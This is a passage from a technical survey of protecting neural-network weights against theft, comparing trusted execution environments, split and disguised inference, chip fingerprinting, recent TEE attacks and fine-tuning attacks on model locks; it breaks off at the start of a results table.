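An owner with no data could still remove the standard 5% and trust the published results, since this worked on every architecture Wang and colleagues tested. That would be riskier for a language model that writes text, because the CoreLocker tests included none, and removing weights by size alone had no measurable effect on five such models in Subramanian and colleagues' tests. The owner of such a model should at least run some ordinary text through the locked copy before releasing it.

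## Running the model in secure hardware

When a model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a thief finds only encrypted weights, so the owner doesn't have to lock the model by choosing weights to remove or scramble. The owner needs no data or further training, and the model keeps its original accuracy.

A TEE also protects the model from people a lock cannot stop, such as customers who hold the key. A customer who runs the model in a TEE gets its answers but never has the weights in readable form.

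The customer can still send many queries and train an imitation on the answers. This is equally possible when a model runs on its owner's server, so *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) treats limiting customers to this "black-box" access as the best protection a TEE can offer. This assumes that nobody breaks into the TEE itself. The main practical objection is that running a model in a TEE is slow.

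### The whole model in a TEE

Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of three image classifiers on a desktop computer. They ran each one entirely in SGX, a TEE built into some Intel processors, and then without protection on the computer's graphics card.

| Network | Whole model in the TEE | Unprotected on the graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 images per second | 495.27 images per second |
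| ResNet-18 | 7.67 | 288.56 |
| VGG-16 | 1.55 | 103.10 |

The protected networks were roughly 38 to 76 times slower, and none came close to the 30 images per second that the team considers the minimum for real-time use. Much of the gap probably comes from running without a graphics card, since a general-purpose processor multiplies large matrices more slowly even without a TEE. System design also matters, as TZ-LLM runs a whole language model under TrustZone with much smaller delays.

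Memory is a harder limit on the cheapest devices. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) report that the trusted execution environment (TEE) on a low-end microcontroller, such as the chip in a sensor, has tens of kilobytes of secure memory, and that even compact models need orders of magnitude more. Their system keeps the model and the program that runs it in a part of ordinary memory that the TEE protects from the device's other software. On a development board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time.

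VECODI also lets the owner limit how many queries a customer can send, which makes it harder to train an imitation of the model. The scheme protects against a thief who reads the device's storage chip, but not one who tampers with the processor or measures its power use.

### Graphics processors with their own protection

One way to recover the lost speed is to extend the TEE to the graphics processor, an arrangement called confidential computing. The main processor's TEE and the graphics processor encrypt what they send each other, and the operating system cannot read the memory that holds the model. The owner checks that both processors are genuine before releasing the decryption key. The whole model then runs on the graphics processor, and the owner doesn't have to split or disguise it.

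Few devices have a chip with a trusted execution environment (TEE). Of ten AI accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared, only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had one. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024. An RTX 4090, a fast home-computer graphics card without a TEE, cost less than $2,000. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) still described mature support as largely confined to Nvidia's recent server chips.

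Confidential graphics processors suit an owner who licenses a valuable model to a company with its own servers. The company may already have the right chips, and its employees could not simply copy the weights. These processors don't yet help a developer who ships a model in a phone app. Newer TEEs for server processors have far more memory, up to 1 terabyte in Intel's TDX, but Zhang and colleagues point out that server processors are still slower than graphics chips.

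### Splitting the model

Devices without a confidential graphics chip can use partitioned inference, which runs the protected part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the rest on an ordinary graphics chip. The graphics chip sends its intermediate results to the TEE when it reaches the protected part, and resumes when the TEE has finished. This is safe only if the part on the graphics chip reveals little about the model.

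Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption. They reviewed 15 designs from 2018 to 2023, sorted ten of them into five groups, and attacked one design from each. Their attacker takes advantage of a common practice, which is to build a private model by fine-tuning a public one:

1. Find a public model with the same architecture as the private one.
2. Copy the exposed private weights into it. If the design disguises them, first undo the disguise by comparing them with the public weights.
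3. Send the protected model a small set of inputs, less than 1% of the size of the training set, and train the copy on the answers.

The table shows how accurate the stolen copies were. The last column gives the accuracy of a stolen copy divided by the accuracy an attacker reaches when the whole model is in the TEE, averaged over three networks and four image collections.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Stolen copy, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Average relative accuracy |
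|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | 91.58% | 4.28 |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 19.88% | 1.00 |

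On average, every split leaked almost as much as an unprotected model. An attacker facing DarkneTZ lacks only the last layer and can train a new one with a few hundred images. Against ShadowNet, the team recovered 95% of the disguised weights. The paper's introduction gives a range of 3.76 to 3.92 for the five designs, but that range omits the higher figures for Serdab and ShadowNet. After more experiments, Li and colleagues reported a range of 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 for an unprotected model.

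The private models in these tests all started from public ones. If an owner had trained a model from scratch, the attacker would have no good substitute for the hidden weights and would probably recover less. The attacker would still get the owner's exposed weights, which for DarkneTZ include every layer except the last.

The exposed weights also leak information about the training data. When Zhang and colleagues tried to determine whether particular images had been in the training set, they were right 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the design, compared with 50% for random guessing. This matters to owners such as hospitals, whose training images are confidential.

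Putting more of the model in the TEE helps, but often only when all of it is inside. The team varied the protected share for the four designs that allow it, looking for the smallest share that reduced the attacker to black-box accuracy. That share was 100% of the computation in 35 of 48 cases and ranged from 37% to 95% in the others.

The team found no way to predict the right share for a new model. The owner would have to build several versions and attack each one, which takes data. So a split that needs no data to build may still need data to configure safely.

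TensorShield, a 2025 design, protects selected blocks of weights instead of whole layers, with a reported speed-up of up to 25.35 times. Setup takes hardware profiling and about 11 evaluation passes over a dataset, so it would count as needing data but not additional training. Like the older designs, it divides a model that has already been trained, so its security depends on how little an attacker can learn from the exposed blocks.

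### Separating the secret part before training

Zhang and colleagues blame the leaks on the order of the steps. Training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so a later split leaves private information on both sides. Their own design, TEESlice, makes the split first:

1. Take a public network as the backbone and leave its weights as they are.
2. Add many small trainable pieces, called slices, that connect nearby layers of the backbone. Each is about 18 times smaller than a backbone layer.
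3. Train the slices on the private data, along with a score for how much each one matters.
4. Remove the slices with the lowest scores and train again, repeating this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

The finished slices run in the trusted execution environment (TEE), and most of the backbone runs on the GPU. An attacker who copies the weights exposed on the GPU gets a publicly available network.

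The thief might still learn about the slices from the values that pass between the two chips. To prevent this, the TEE adds a random mask r to each list of values h before sending it out. A backbone layer g that only multiplies and adds has the property

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

so the TEE can subtract g(r) from the result to get the correct answer. It can compute g(r) in advance, because r doesn't depend on the user's input. ReLU and other non-linear functions don't have this property, so they run inside the TEE.

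The same attack that reached 92.61% against SOTER reached 31.40% against TEESlice. Over all 12 combinations of network and image collection, the copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.23 times as accurate as in the black-box case. TEESlice thus protects the model much better than the older splits, though not quite as well as keeping the whole model inside the secure hardware. A further test with up to 30,000 queries showed no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and keeping the whole model inside.

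On average, only about 5% of the computation took place in the TEE. The protected models processed 41 to 86 images per second, which is fast enough for real-time use. The slices, the non-linear functions and the transfers between chips took up 97% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases. The largest loss was on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79%.

Unlike the older splits, TEESlice needs training data and a training run. An owner with a finished model has to train again to use TEESlice. For an owner who hasn't trained yet, it may add little training time, because Zhang and colleagues gave it the same total training time as an ordinary model. In the 2024 table's terms, TEESlice needs data and hardware support, and it needs additional training only if the owner already has a finished model.

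The design also depends on having a public backbone. Li and colleagues extend it to language models with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The TEE has to protect only the add-ons. This suits a company that has adapted a public model to its own work, but it doesn't help a developer whose base model is secret, because the design leaves that model exposed.

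### Disguising every weight

The remaining approach keeps the model's structure and disguises all the weights with a secret transformation. The graphics chip multiplies using the disguised weights, which don't reveal the real ones, and the TEE corrects the result.

A linear layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to give XW. In Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, the TEE chooses secret random matrices P, Q and R, each of which has an inverse. It gives the graphics chip PXQ in place of the input and Q⁻¹WR in place of the weights. The chip then computes

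(PXQ)(Q⁻¹WR) = P(XW)R

because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The TEE multiplies by P⁻¹ on the left and R⁻¹ on the right to recover XW.

For example, let the input be X = (2, 1) and let the rows of W be (1, 0) and (2, 3). The correct output is (4, 3). Because the input has only one row, P is a single number, which we can set to 1. Suppose Q has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and R has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The chip receives the input (2, 3) and weights with rows (−4, −3) and (5, 3), and returns (7, 3). To reverse R, the TEE subtracts the second number from the first, which gives (4, 3).

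Reversing a dense matrix like R for every layer could take the TEE about as much work as the original multiplication. Designers have therefore used simpler disguises or passed the output of one disguised layer directly to another.

Several of the simpler designs disguise the weights by multiplying each column by a secret number and shuffling the columns, which the secure hardware can reverse with little computation. If a column is pictured as an arrow, this changes its length and its place in the list, but the arrow still lies along the same line. Fine-tuning usually changes that direction only a little, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to those of the public model that was fine-tuned. *Game of Arrows* (2025) broke five widely adopted schemes this way and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow by adding a different multiple of one secret vector.

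In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak was published, Liu and colleagues broke it. They showed that the added vectors share a structure that an attacker can see by looking at the whole layer instead of one column at a time. They rebuilt the weights from the disguised file and the public starting model, without any queries or training data. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

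The ArrowCloak paper had also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography, but Liu and colleagues found that this argument doesn't hold. Using several hundred secret vectors instead of one made the rebuilt models much less accurate, but the TEE had to store and compute more.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), a newer scheme, may have a similar weakness. It disguises convolutional layers by subtracting a secret combination of random filters from each real one. The graphics chip applies the altered filters, the random ones and some decoys, and the TEE adds the missing part back. The version designed for speed subtracts the same combination, v, from every filter in a layer. The difference between two altered filters on the chip, (W₁ − v) − (W₂ − v), therefore equals the difference between the originals, W₁ − W₂. The scheme also shuffles the filters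 and their channels, but Zheng and colleagues report no test of an attack that uses these differences.

The paper reports that the attacks it tested were only 0.56 times as accurate as black-box theft. The effective figure is 1, because an attacker who did worse with the disguised weights could ignore them and use black-box theft instead. The scheme ran at 71% of the speed of a baseline that combines a TEE and a graphics chip, compared with 56% for GroupCover, an earlier scheme for disguising weights. The paper appears to be an unfinished draft, because its abstract still contains a note to replace the headline overhead figure with the real one.

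Amulet keeps the dense matrices instead of using simple disguises. It chains the layers together, so the R that hides one layer's output becomes the Q of the next layer and cancels on the graphics chip. The TEE only disguises the input and restores the final answer, so each query takes two exchanges regardless of the network's depth.

Applying ReLU, the non-linear function between layers, to mixed-up values doesn't give mixed-up versions of the right values. Amulet therefore replaces the mixing with a shuffle and multiplication by random positive numbers before applying ReLU. ReLU works correctly on these values, since ReLU(cx) = c × ReLU(x) for any positive c. The graphics chip then restores the original mixing for the next layer.

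On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the graphics card. It was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE and roughly two to three times faster than TEESlice. The tests covered 12 models, including BERT and four sizes of GPT-2, and the disguise changed none of their answers. Amulet also needs no data or training, so by these figures it comes closest to fully protecting a trained model at a usable speed on ordinary hardware.

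Disguising the model enlarges its file from 43 to 56 megabytes for ResNet-18 and from 223 to 677 for ResNet-152. Each query also uses up a set of random masks, which the device prepares while idle. Preparing a set takes 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.723 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, and the speed figures don't include this time.

Mao and colleagues tested the language models as classifiers, which produce a result in one pass. A model that generates text needs a pass for each new token. If each pass needed its own masks, preparing them for a 100-token answer would take more than a minute.

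Amulet's security argument is stronger than those for the simpler disguises, but weaker than the paper suggests. Mao and colleagues give a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, but it assumes that all possible mixing matrices are equally likely. No probability distribution can make them equally likely when their entries can be arbitrarily large, and Amulet draws each entry from between −1 and 1.

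Multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices never changes its rank (the number of linearly independent rows), so a thief can compute the rank of W from the disguised version. The rank is of little use to the thief, but this leak means the guarantee is not exact. The paper supports the proof by comparing the distributions of disguised and original weights, but ArrowCloak shows that weights can look well hidden by one measure and still be recoverable by another.

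### Tying a model to a chip without a TEE

Some schemes use a chip's physical peculiarities as the key. Clifford and colleagues propose several such fingerprints for graphics cards. One is the number of clock cycles a card takes to add numbers repeatedly, written as five hexadecimal digits. Another comes from rounding errors, which differ slightly because chips and software libraries do the same arithmetic differently. The owner encrypts the weights with a key derived from the fingerprint, and the authorised card decrypts them by measuring its own fingerprint.

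On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 protected this way scored 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with a wrong one. However, these fingerprints identify a type of chip, not an individual card. The RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 use the same chip design, and both give the clock fingerprint 4b85a. A thief could buy or rent a suitable card, or try the eight entries printed in the paper.

The thief could also try every possible value. Five hexadecimal digits allow 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Each guess took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the encryption method, so a single processor could try them all in at most 33 days. Rounding errors are harder to guess, but they change with the software version, so a routine update could lock out a paying customer.

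A more secure option is a physically unclonable function, the kind of circuit that Authority Backdoor uses. Clifford and colleagues suggest using the random state in which a graphics card's memory starts up for this. This state can provide more than 256 bits and distinguish individual cards, but about 5% of the bits change between readings, so the device has to correct them.

With any of these fingerprints, the card decrypts the weights into ordinary memory when it loads the model, so someone with an authorised card could copy them. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and intend them to supplement encryption and TEEs.

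Encrypting with a fingerprint takes no data or training. The customer must own one particular type of card and ask for a new copy of the model after replacing it. Although the scheme arguably needs no hardware support, since the card is an ordinary product and not a secure or specially built device, listing it that way would hide these restrictions and be misleading.

The same team also tried a weaker lock, which does need data and additional training. The owner fine-tunes the model so that it works in one compressed format and fails in another. This is useful when only the authorised chip can process the working format quickly. A thief can imitate that format in software and get full accuracy, but the model runs more slowly, at roughly half the speed in tests with the language model OPT-2.7B.

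*Older and Wiser* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes deliberately ageing authorised chips so that they compute differently from other chips. The scheme is for accelerators that multiply numbers inside their memory by sensing small voltages. Running a memory cell at a high voltage for a couple of weeks ages its transistors. The cell still stores the right bit, so a normal read does not reveal the ageing, but the cell contributes a weaker signal to the multiplication.

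The manufacturer ages a random selection of cells. The owner then fine-tunes the model in a simulator to minimise

L(aged) − λL(normal)

where L(aged) is the loss on the aged chip, L(normal) is the loss on an ordinary one, and λ sets the balance between them. The first term keeps the model accurate on authorised chips, and the second makes it fail elsewhere.

In the standard test, 90% of the cells were aged and gave 24% of their normal signal. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 stayed close to their original accuracy on the aged chip but scored about 10% on other chips. Ten years of ordinary use should lower accuracy by no more than a percentage point. These results all come from simulations, so it is unclear how precisely a factory could age real chips. However, random variations of up to 10% in the amount of ageing made little difference.

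Lin and colleagues argue that a thief would have to find out which cells are aged, and a chip with about a million cells has 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible patterns, which is too many to try. A thief might still be able to fit a pattern gradually in a simulator, using labelled images to check whether each change improves accuracy, or fine-tune the stolen weights to work on a normal chip. Lin and colleagues assume that the thief has no data for either.

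Device ageing would have a "yes" in all three columns of the 2024 table, as HPNN does. Unlike HPNN, it needs no extra circuits on the chip and doesn't make the model run slower or use more energy.

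## Whether a lock can do without secure hardware

In the 2024 table, HPNN is the only one of the seven schemes with a "yes" for hardware support. But every lock has a key, and an authorised device must store and use that key. If it does both in ordinary memory, anyone who controls the device can copy the key or the unlocked model. Whether a lock needs secure hardware therefore depends on whether the owner wants to keep out people who control an authorised device.

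### Where each paper keeps the key

| Scheme | Key | Where the paper keeps it | Hardware support in the 2024 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | Positions and changes of 23 to 48 weights | With the authorised user | No |
| NNSplitter | Positions of a few hundred weights and one value | In a TEE | No |
| CoreLocker | About 5% of the weights | A TEE is one option | No |
| HPNN | One bit for each protected neuron | In a trusted chip | Yes |
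| Deep-Lock | One master key | On the device, possibly in a security chip | Not listed |

The "no" for NNSplitter is the hardest to defend. Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that authorised users reach the secrets "with the support of the trusted execution environment" (TEE). The ordinary processor runs the locked weights layer by layer, and the TEE corrects the channels that come out wrong. Without a TEE, the design cannot hide these corrections from the user.

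HPNN's chip and NNSplitter's TEE both serve only to keep the key from the user, who could otherwise unlock the weights and run the model on any computer. Yet HPNN is marked "yes" for hardware support and NNSplitter "no", perhaps because HPNN needs a purpose-built accelerator, while many phones already have a TEE. That is a real difference in cost, but both count as hardware support.

The "no" for AdvParams matches its paper, in which Xue and colleagues say the method doesn't need hardware support. They give the key directly to the authorised user, and a key with 48 entries is short enough to email.

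It is less clear whether CoreLocker can do without secure hardware. Wang and colleagues send the key through a secure channel, which protects it on the way to the user but not after it arrives. They mention TEE-based management as a way to make access revocable or increase assurance, so the TEE is optional.

In the later AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues say that with AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, the device keeps the secrets in a protected environment and combines them with the locked model inside a secure enclave, another name for a TEE. They also cite CoreLocker as an example of a TEE-based system. By this account, all three schemes should have a "yes". The description doesn't fit AdvParams as Xue and colleagues published it, so it is better evidence of how Wang's team expects owners to use these locks than of what the original designs require.

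A Deep-Lock user supplies the master key with every query. For a model on a device, Alam and colleagues suggest storing the key in a trusted platform module, a small security chip, and assume that an attacker can't read it there. But such a chip stores keys and doesn't run neural networks, so another processor still has to decrypt the weights. Decrypting them anew for each query shortens the time they are exposed, but someone who can read the memory during a query could still copy them.

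### Using the key without revealing it

A key fits in a TEE only if it is smaller than the secure memory for trusted applications, which Zhou and colleagues put at about 10 MB. NNSplitter's key of 301 numbers takes up about 1.2 KB at four bytes per number. CoreLocker's key would take up about 2 MB for ResNet-18 (a 43 MB file), about 11 MB for ResNet-152 (a 223 MB file), and about 700 MB for a language model with 7 billion two-byte weights.

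If a device keeps the key in a TEE but restores the weights in ordinary memory, an attacker can copy the restored model from there. The TEE therefore has to do the part of the computation that uses the key, and even then its results can reveal the key.

For example, suppose NNSplitter has changed a filter's weights from (0, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2). An attacker who controls the operating system sees the filter's inputs, the wrong outputs from the ordinary processor and, if the TEE returns them undisguised, the corrected outputs:

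| Input | Locked output | Corrected output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the changes to the two weights are s₁ and s₂, then 3s₁ + s₂ = 1.2 and s₁ + 2s₂ = 0.4. The solution is s₁ = 0.4 and s₂ = 0, so the attacker unlocks the filter by subtracting 0.4 from the first weight.

A 3 × 3 filter with 64 input channels has 576 weights, so the attacker needs at most 576 independent equations to solve for them. If the filter produces a 32 × 32 grid of outputs, each image gives up to 1,024 equations, so one or two images could be enough. To prevent this, the TEE has to disguise the values it sends back, as TEESlice does with random masks.

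An owner who keeps the key on a server to avoid secure hardware faces the same problem. The user's device would send intermediate values to the server, which would apply the correction and send back the results. If the server didn't disguise the results, the user could solve for the key in the same way. The device would also need an internet connection and a round trip to the server for each locked layer. With 18 locked layers and 50 milliseconds per trip, each image would take 0.9 seconds longer.

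### Three attackers

The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues separates attackers who obtain the stored model from those who observe it while it runs. A paying user could also unlock the model and pass it on without any technical attack.

An outsider might copy the locked model from a stolen backup or a badly configured server. A key in ordinary storage is enough to stop them if it is stored separately from the model and the lock resists attempts to repair the model. An app package that contains both the locked model and its key gives no protection.

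An attacker who controls the device can wait until an authorised app unlocks the model and then read the memory. With AdvParams and CoreLocker, the memory then holds a complete, working model. Wang and colleagues criticise encrypted models because the device has to decode them before use, which may leave them open to attack. The same objection applies equally to CoreLocker once the device has put the missing weights back.

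For phone apps, the outsider can often become this second attacker by installing the app on their own phone. The 2020 study of Android apps obtained its decrypted models this way. The same method would probably have defeated a lock whose key stays in ordinary memory.

A paying customer can pass on either the key or the unlocked model. Giving each customer a different key would help the owner identify who leaked a key. But AdvParams and CoreLocker restore the same original weights for everyone, so the owner can't tell who leaked an unlocked model unless the owner has also added a mark.

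Changing the key later doesn't take back what a customer already has. In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues suggest changing keys so that old ones become obsolete after updates. But AdaLoc's updates leave the rest of the network unchanged, so an old key still unlocks the version it came with, and a former customer would lose only the improvements.

The table shows which attackers each arrangement stops, assuming that the lock resists repair and nobody breaks into the TEE.

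| Arrangement | Outsider with the file | Someone who controls the device | Paying user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key kept and used in ordinary memory | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Key kept in a TEE, model restored in ordinary memory | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Key kept and used in a TEE, results disguised | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped from copying the model |

If the owner is worried only about outsiders, AdvParams, CoreLocker and Deep-Lock don't need secure hardware. Versions of NNSplitter and HPNN that gave the key directly to the user wouldn't need it either. If the owner also wants to stop the other two attackers, all five locks need secure hardware for use on a customer's device. Neither standard separates HPNN from the other four locks.

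NNSplitter needs secure hardware under its own threat model, because Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can extract a model from memory. The case for CoreLocker is mixed. Its formal attacker has the locked weights but not the key, which suggests that the scheme can do without secure hardware. But Wang and colleagues also want to prevent companies that receive the model from subletting it without permission, and without secure hardware, a company that has paid for the key can sublet the unlocked model.

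### Using a lock and a TEE together

Wang and colleagues reply in the AdaLoc paper that locks and TEEs are complementary. A TEE protects a model only while the model is inside it. If a working copy gets out, anyone can run it, whereas a locked copy is useless without the key. They therefore trust the TEE to store and release the key, and exclude attacks on the TEE from their threat model.

A lock helps when the copy that leaks is the locked one, but ordinary encryption protects a stored file equally well and reveals less about the weights. A lock adds more when the device needs to run most of the model outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), since encrypted weights normally can't be used until the device decrypts them.

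*CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential computing leaves the weights unencrypted in the graphics processor's memory and relies on access controls to keep other programs out. If that memory held only locked weights and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor applied the key, an attacker who got past the access controls would find a locked model. The TEE would still have to disguise its results, and the extra exchanges between the two processors would slow the model down.

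A lock doesn't help if an attacker breaks into the trusted execution environment (TEE) where the device combines the key with the weights, because the attacker can then take the working model.

### Attacks on TEEs since 2025

Recent attacks have made this a practical concern. Most target confidential virtual machines, in which a TEE protects a whole virtual computer from the company that runs the server. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

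Several attacks need physical access to install an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory modules. Intel says two such attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose assets protected by SGX, including attestation keys. Battering RAM could also read and change protected memory.

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, extended this kind of attack to newer servers. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack needs physical access, control of the operating system's kernel and equipment costing less than $1,000. It exposed attestation keys on fully updated Intel machines and signing keys inside a protected AMD virtual machine. The team also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs without TEE protection, including a front end for a language model.

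In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described an interposer system built from $159 of parts. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server and control of its software. On Intel TDX, the attack exposed the memory of protected virtual machines and let the attacker forge attestation reports. It had a more limited impact on AMD SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

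Other attacks on AMD processors need only software access:

- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, gained read and write access to a protected virtual machine's memory and forged attestation reports.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the extraction of a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack that can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.
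- *SKYFALL* exposed data from protected virtual machines, along with other protected data inside the processor.

Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reports that Mior and SKYFALL both need control of the hypervisor, the program that manages the server's virtual machines. Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the software that starts the server. An outside hacker would have to gain this access first, but a company running the model on its own servers already has it.

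Forged attestation may be the most serious result for a model owner, because a customer who forged it convincingly could receive the decryption key on an unprotected machine and decrypt the whole model. Adding a lock wouldn't help if the owner released the lock's key after the same attestation check.

### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel and AMD don't promise that their TEEs will prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the new research didn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for the attack. SC Media reports that both companies also said DDRop was outside their threat models.

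AMD's exclusion doesn't cover attacks that use only software. The company assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671.

The physical attacks are hard to fix on existing machines. Chuang and colleagues report that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in Intel's processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust new hardware. Intel had recommended an integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that attackers could still forge attestation for their own virtual machines with that mode on.

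In October 2026, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX in favour of TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* notes that the company didn't give security as the reason. Moving to TDX wouldn't solve the security problem, because TEE.fail and DDRop both affect TDX.

Owners can reduce the risk by controlling where the model runs. Intel advises anyone relying on a TEE to understand how well its operator protects the machine physically. Chuang and colleagues say some services now check that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only particular processors. This suits an owner whose customers rent servers from a trusted cloud company. It helps less when a customer insists on running the model in its own building, because the customer, who might steal the model, is then also responsible for guarding the server.

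None of these attacks shows that the TEEs in phones fail in the same way. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that users of everyday phones and laptops don't need to worry about DDRop. The results weaken the case for using server TEEs to protect a key from a customer with physical access, but such a customer could get the key even more easily from ordinary memory.

### What would settle the dispute

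The most direct test would be to unlock each model on a device, give an attacker control of the operating system and measure the accuracy of whatever they could copy. In the main robustness tests for AdvParams, NNSplitter, CoreLocker and Deep-Lock, the attacker instead tries to repair the locked file. If AdvParams or CoreLocker keeps its key in ordinary memory, the attacker seems certain to succeed, because the complete model is there to copy. Owners would learn more from testing NNSplitter, where the result depends on what the TEE sends back.

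In a similar test for trusted execution environments (TEEs), researchers would try to steal a complete model from a phone and from a customer's server, and report the time, money and access required. An owner could then compare the cost of the theft with the value of the model.

Owners also need to know how models leak. A lock without secure hardware could prevent many thefts if most thieves obtain only a stored file, but it would prevent few if most leaks come from people with permission to run the model, as in the Mistral leak. A count of confirmed leaks, noting whether each thief could also have obtained the key, would show which attacker to assume in the hardware column.

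## Whether cheaply made locks resist attackers who have data

An outsider who has only the locked file can still try to repair it by fine-tuning. The threat is greatest for locks that take little work to make, such as CoreLocker, AdvParams and NNSplitter, because they leave about 95% or more of the original weights unchanged.

Wang and colleagues argue that CoreLocker resists repair because removing the most important weights is "a fundamental disruption" rather than a superficial change. They also say that fine-tuning and pruning can remove the keys of earlier locks such as AdvParams and NNSplitter, but the fine-tuning study they cite is a 2018 paper on watermarks that predates both locks. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research centre with its own protection method, however, identified fine-tuning as a "major threat" to networks in which only some of the weights are encrypted.

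### Pruning and clipping

The claim of fundamental disruption comes from a pruning test. An attacker who prunes a locked model hopes to delete the lock's wrong values along with the smallest weights. Wang and colleagues pruned 20% and 40% of three locked Fashion-MNIST networks, and average accuracy rose by at most 1.04 points. This is weak evidence for the lock, because CoreLocker has already removed its key weights and deleting more weights could hardly restore them.

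Xue and colleagues pruned AdvParams models by 10% to 90%, and accuracy never rose above 17.65%. Pruning is also an easy attack for this lock to resist, because it removes the smallest weights first, and the shifts in AdvParams often leave a weight larger than most of its neighbours. The paper's introduction says that accuracy stays as low as 17.64% after three attacks, but that figure comes from pruning. The other two attacks raised accuracy to between 43.80% and 63.92%.

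Zhou and colleagues tested an attack better suited to their lock, NNSplitter, which lowers accuracy by giving some weights large new values. The attacker sets a limit and reduces every larger weight to that limit. As the limit tightens, accuracy rises to just under 50% at best, then falls because the attacker starts to damage normal weights too. The attacker needs no training, only enough labelled images to choose the limit.

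### Fine-tuning with a small dataset

All three teams also tried fine-tuning on CIFAR-10:

- CoreLocker: the attacker has 2,500 or 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. Wang and colleagues drew a new random sample for each of three trials.
- NNSplitter: the attacker has between 1% and 10% of the training images. Zhou and colleagues ran five trials.
- AdvParams: the attacker has 1,000 images from the test set and makes 100 passes through them. Xue and colleagues measured accuracy on the other 9,000.

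CoreLocker's attacker gained 15 to 17 points with 2,500 images and 24 to 30 points with 5,000, depending on the network, so recovery was still increasing with the amount of data. Wang and colleagues say many people would consider even 10% of the training data unrealistic for an attacker to have. But they point out that owners often collect training data from the internet, where an attacker could find some of the same images.

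### An attacker who knows the method

Xue and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything about AdvParams except the key. This attacker runs the locking algorithm on the locked model to guess which weights the owner changed, then calculates the shifts and subtracts them. The size of a shift is easy to calculate because it depends on the layer's range, which the lock barely affects. Finding the changed weights is harder because the locked model's gradients differ from the original's.

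The attack raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 62.03%, the Fashion-MNIST network's to 56.28% and the traffic-sign network's to 63.92%. Xue and colleagues call these accuracies low and conclude that the lock is robust. However, the attack involves no further training, and an attacker who then fine-tuned the partly repaired model would probably do better than with either attack alone. Xue and colleagues didn't test this combination.

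Wang and colleagues' main robustness tests don't include a comparable attack on CoreLocker. The missing weights leave zeros, so an attacker who knew the method could train only those weights and keep the intact ones fixed. The AdaLoc experiments suggest this is worth trying, because training only the top 5% of the weights was enough to learn new image tasks. However, those weights started training from their original values, which an attacker wouldn't have.

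### The results on one scale

The locked networks started from slightly different accuracies, so a fairer measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the attacker recovers:

share = (accuracy after attack − locked accuracy) / (original accuracy − locked accuracy)

The attack on NNSplitter recovers about 47% of the accuracy lost to locking, calculated as (48.75 − 10.78) / (92.39 − 10.78). The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. For CoreLocker, the accuracy after the attack is the locked accuracy plus the reported average gain.

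| Lock and network | Attacker's images | Original | Locked | After attack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
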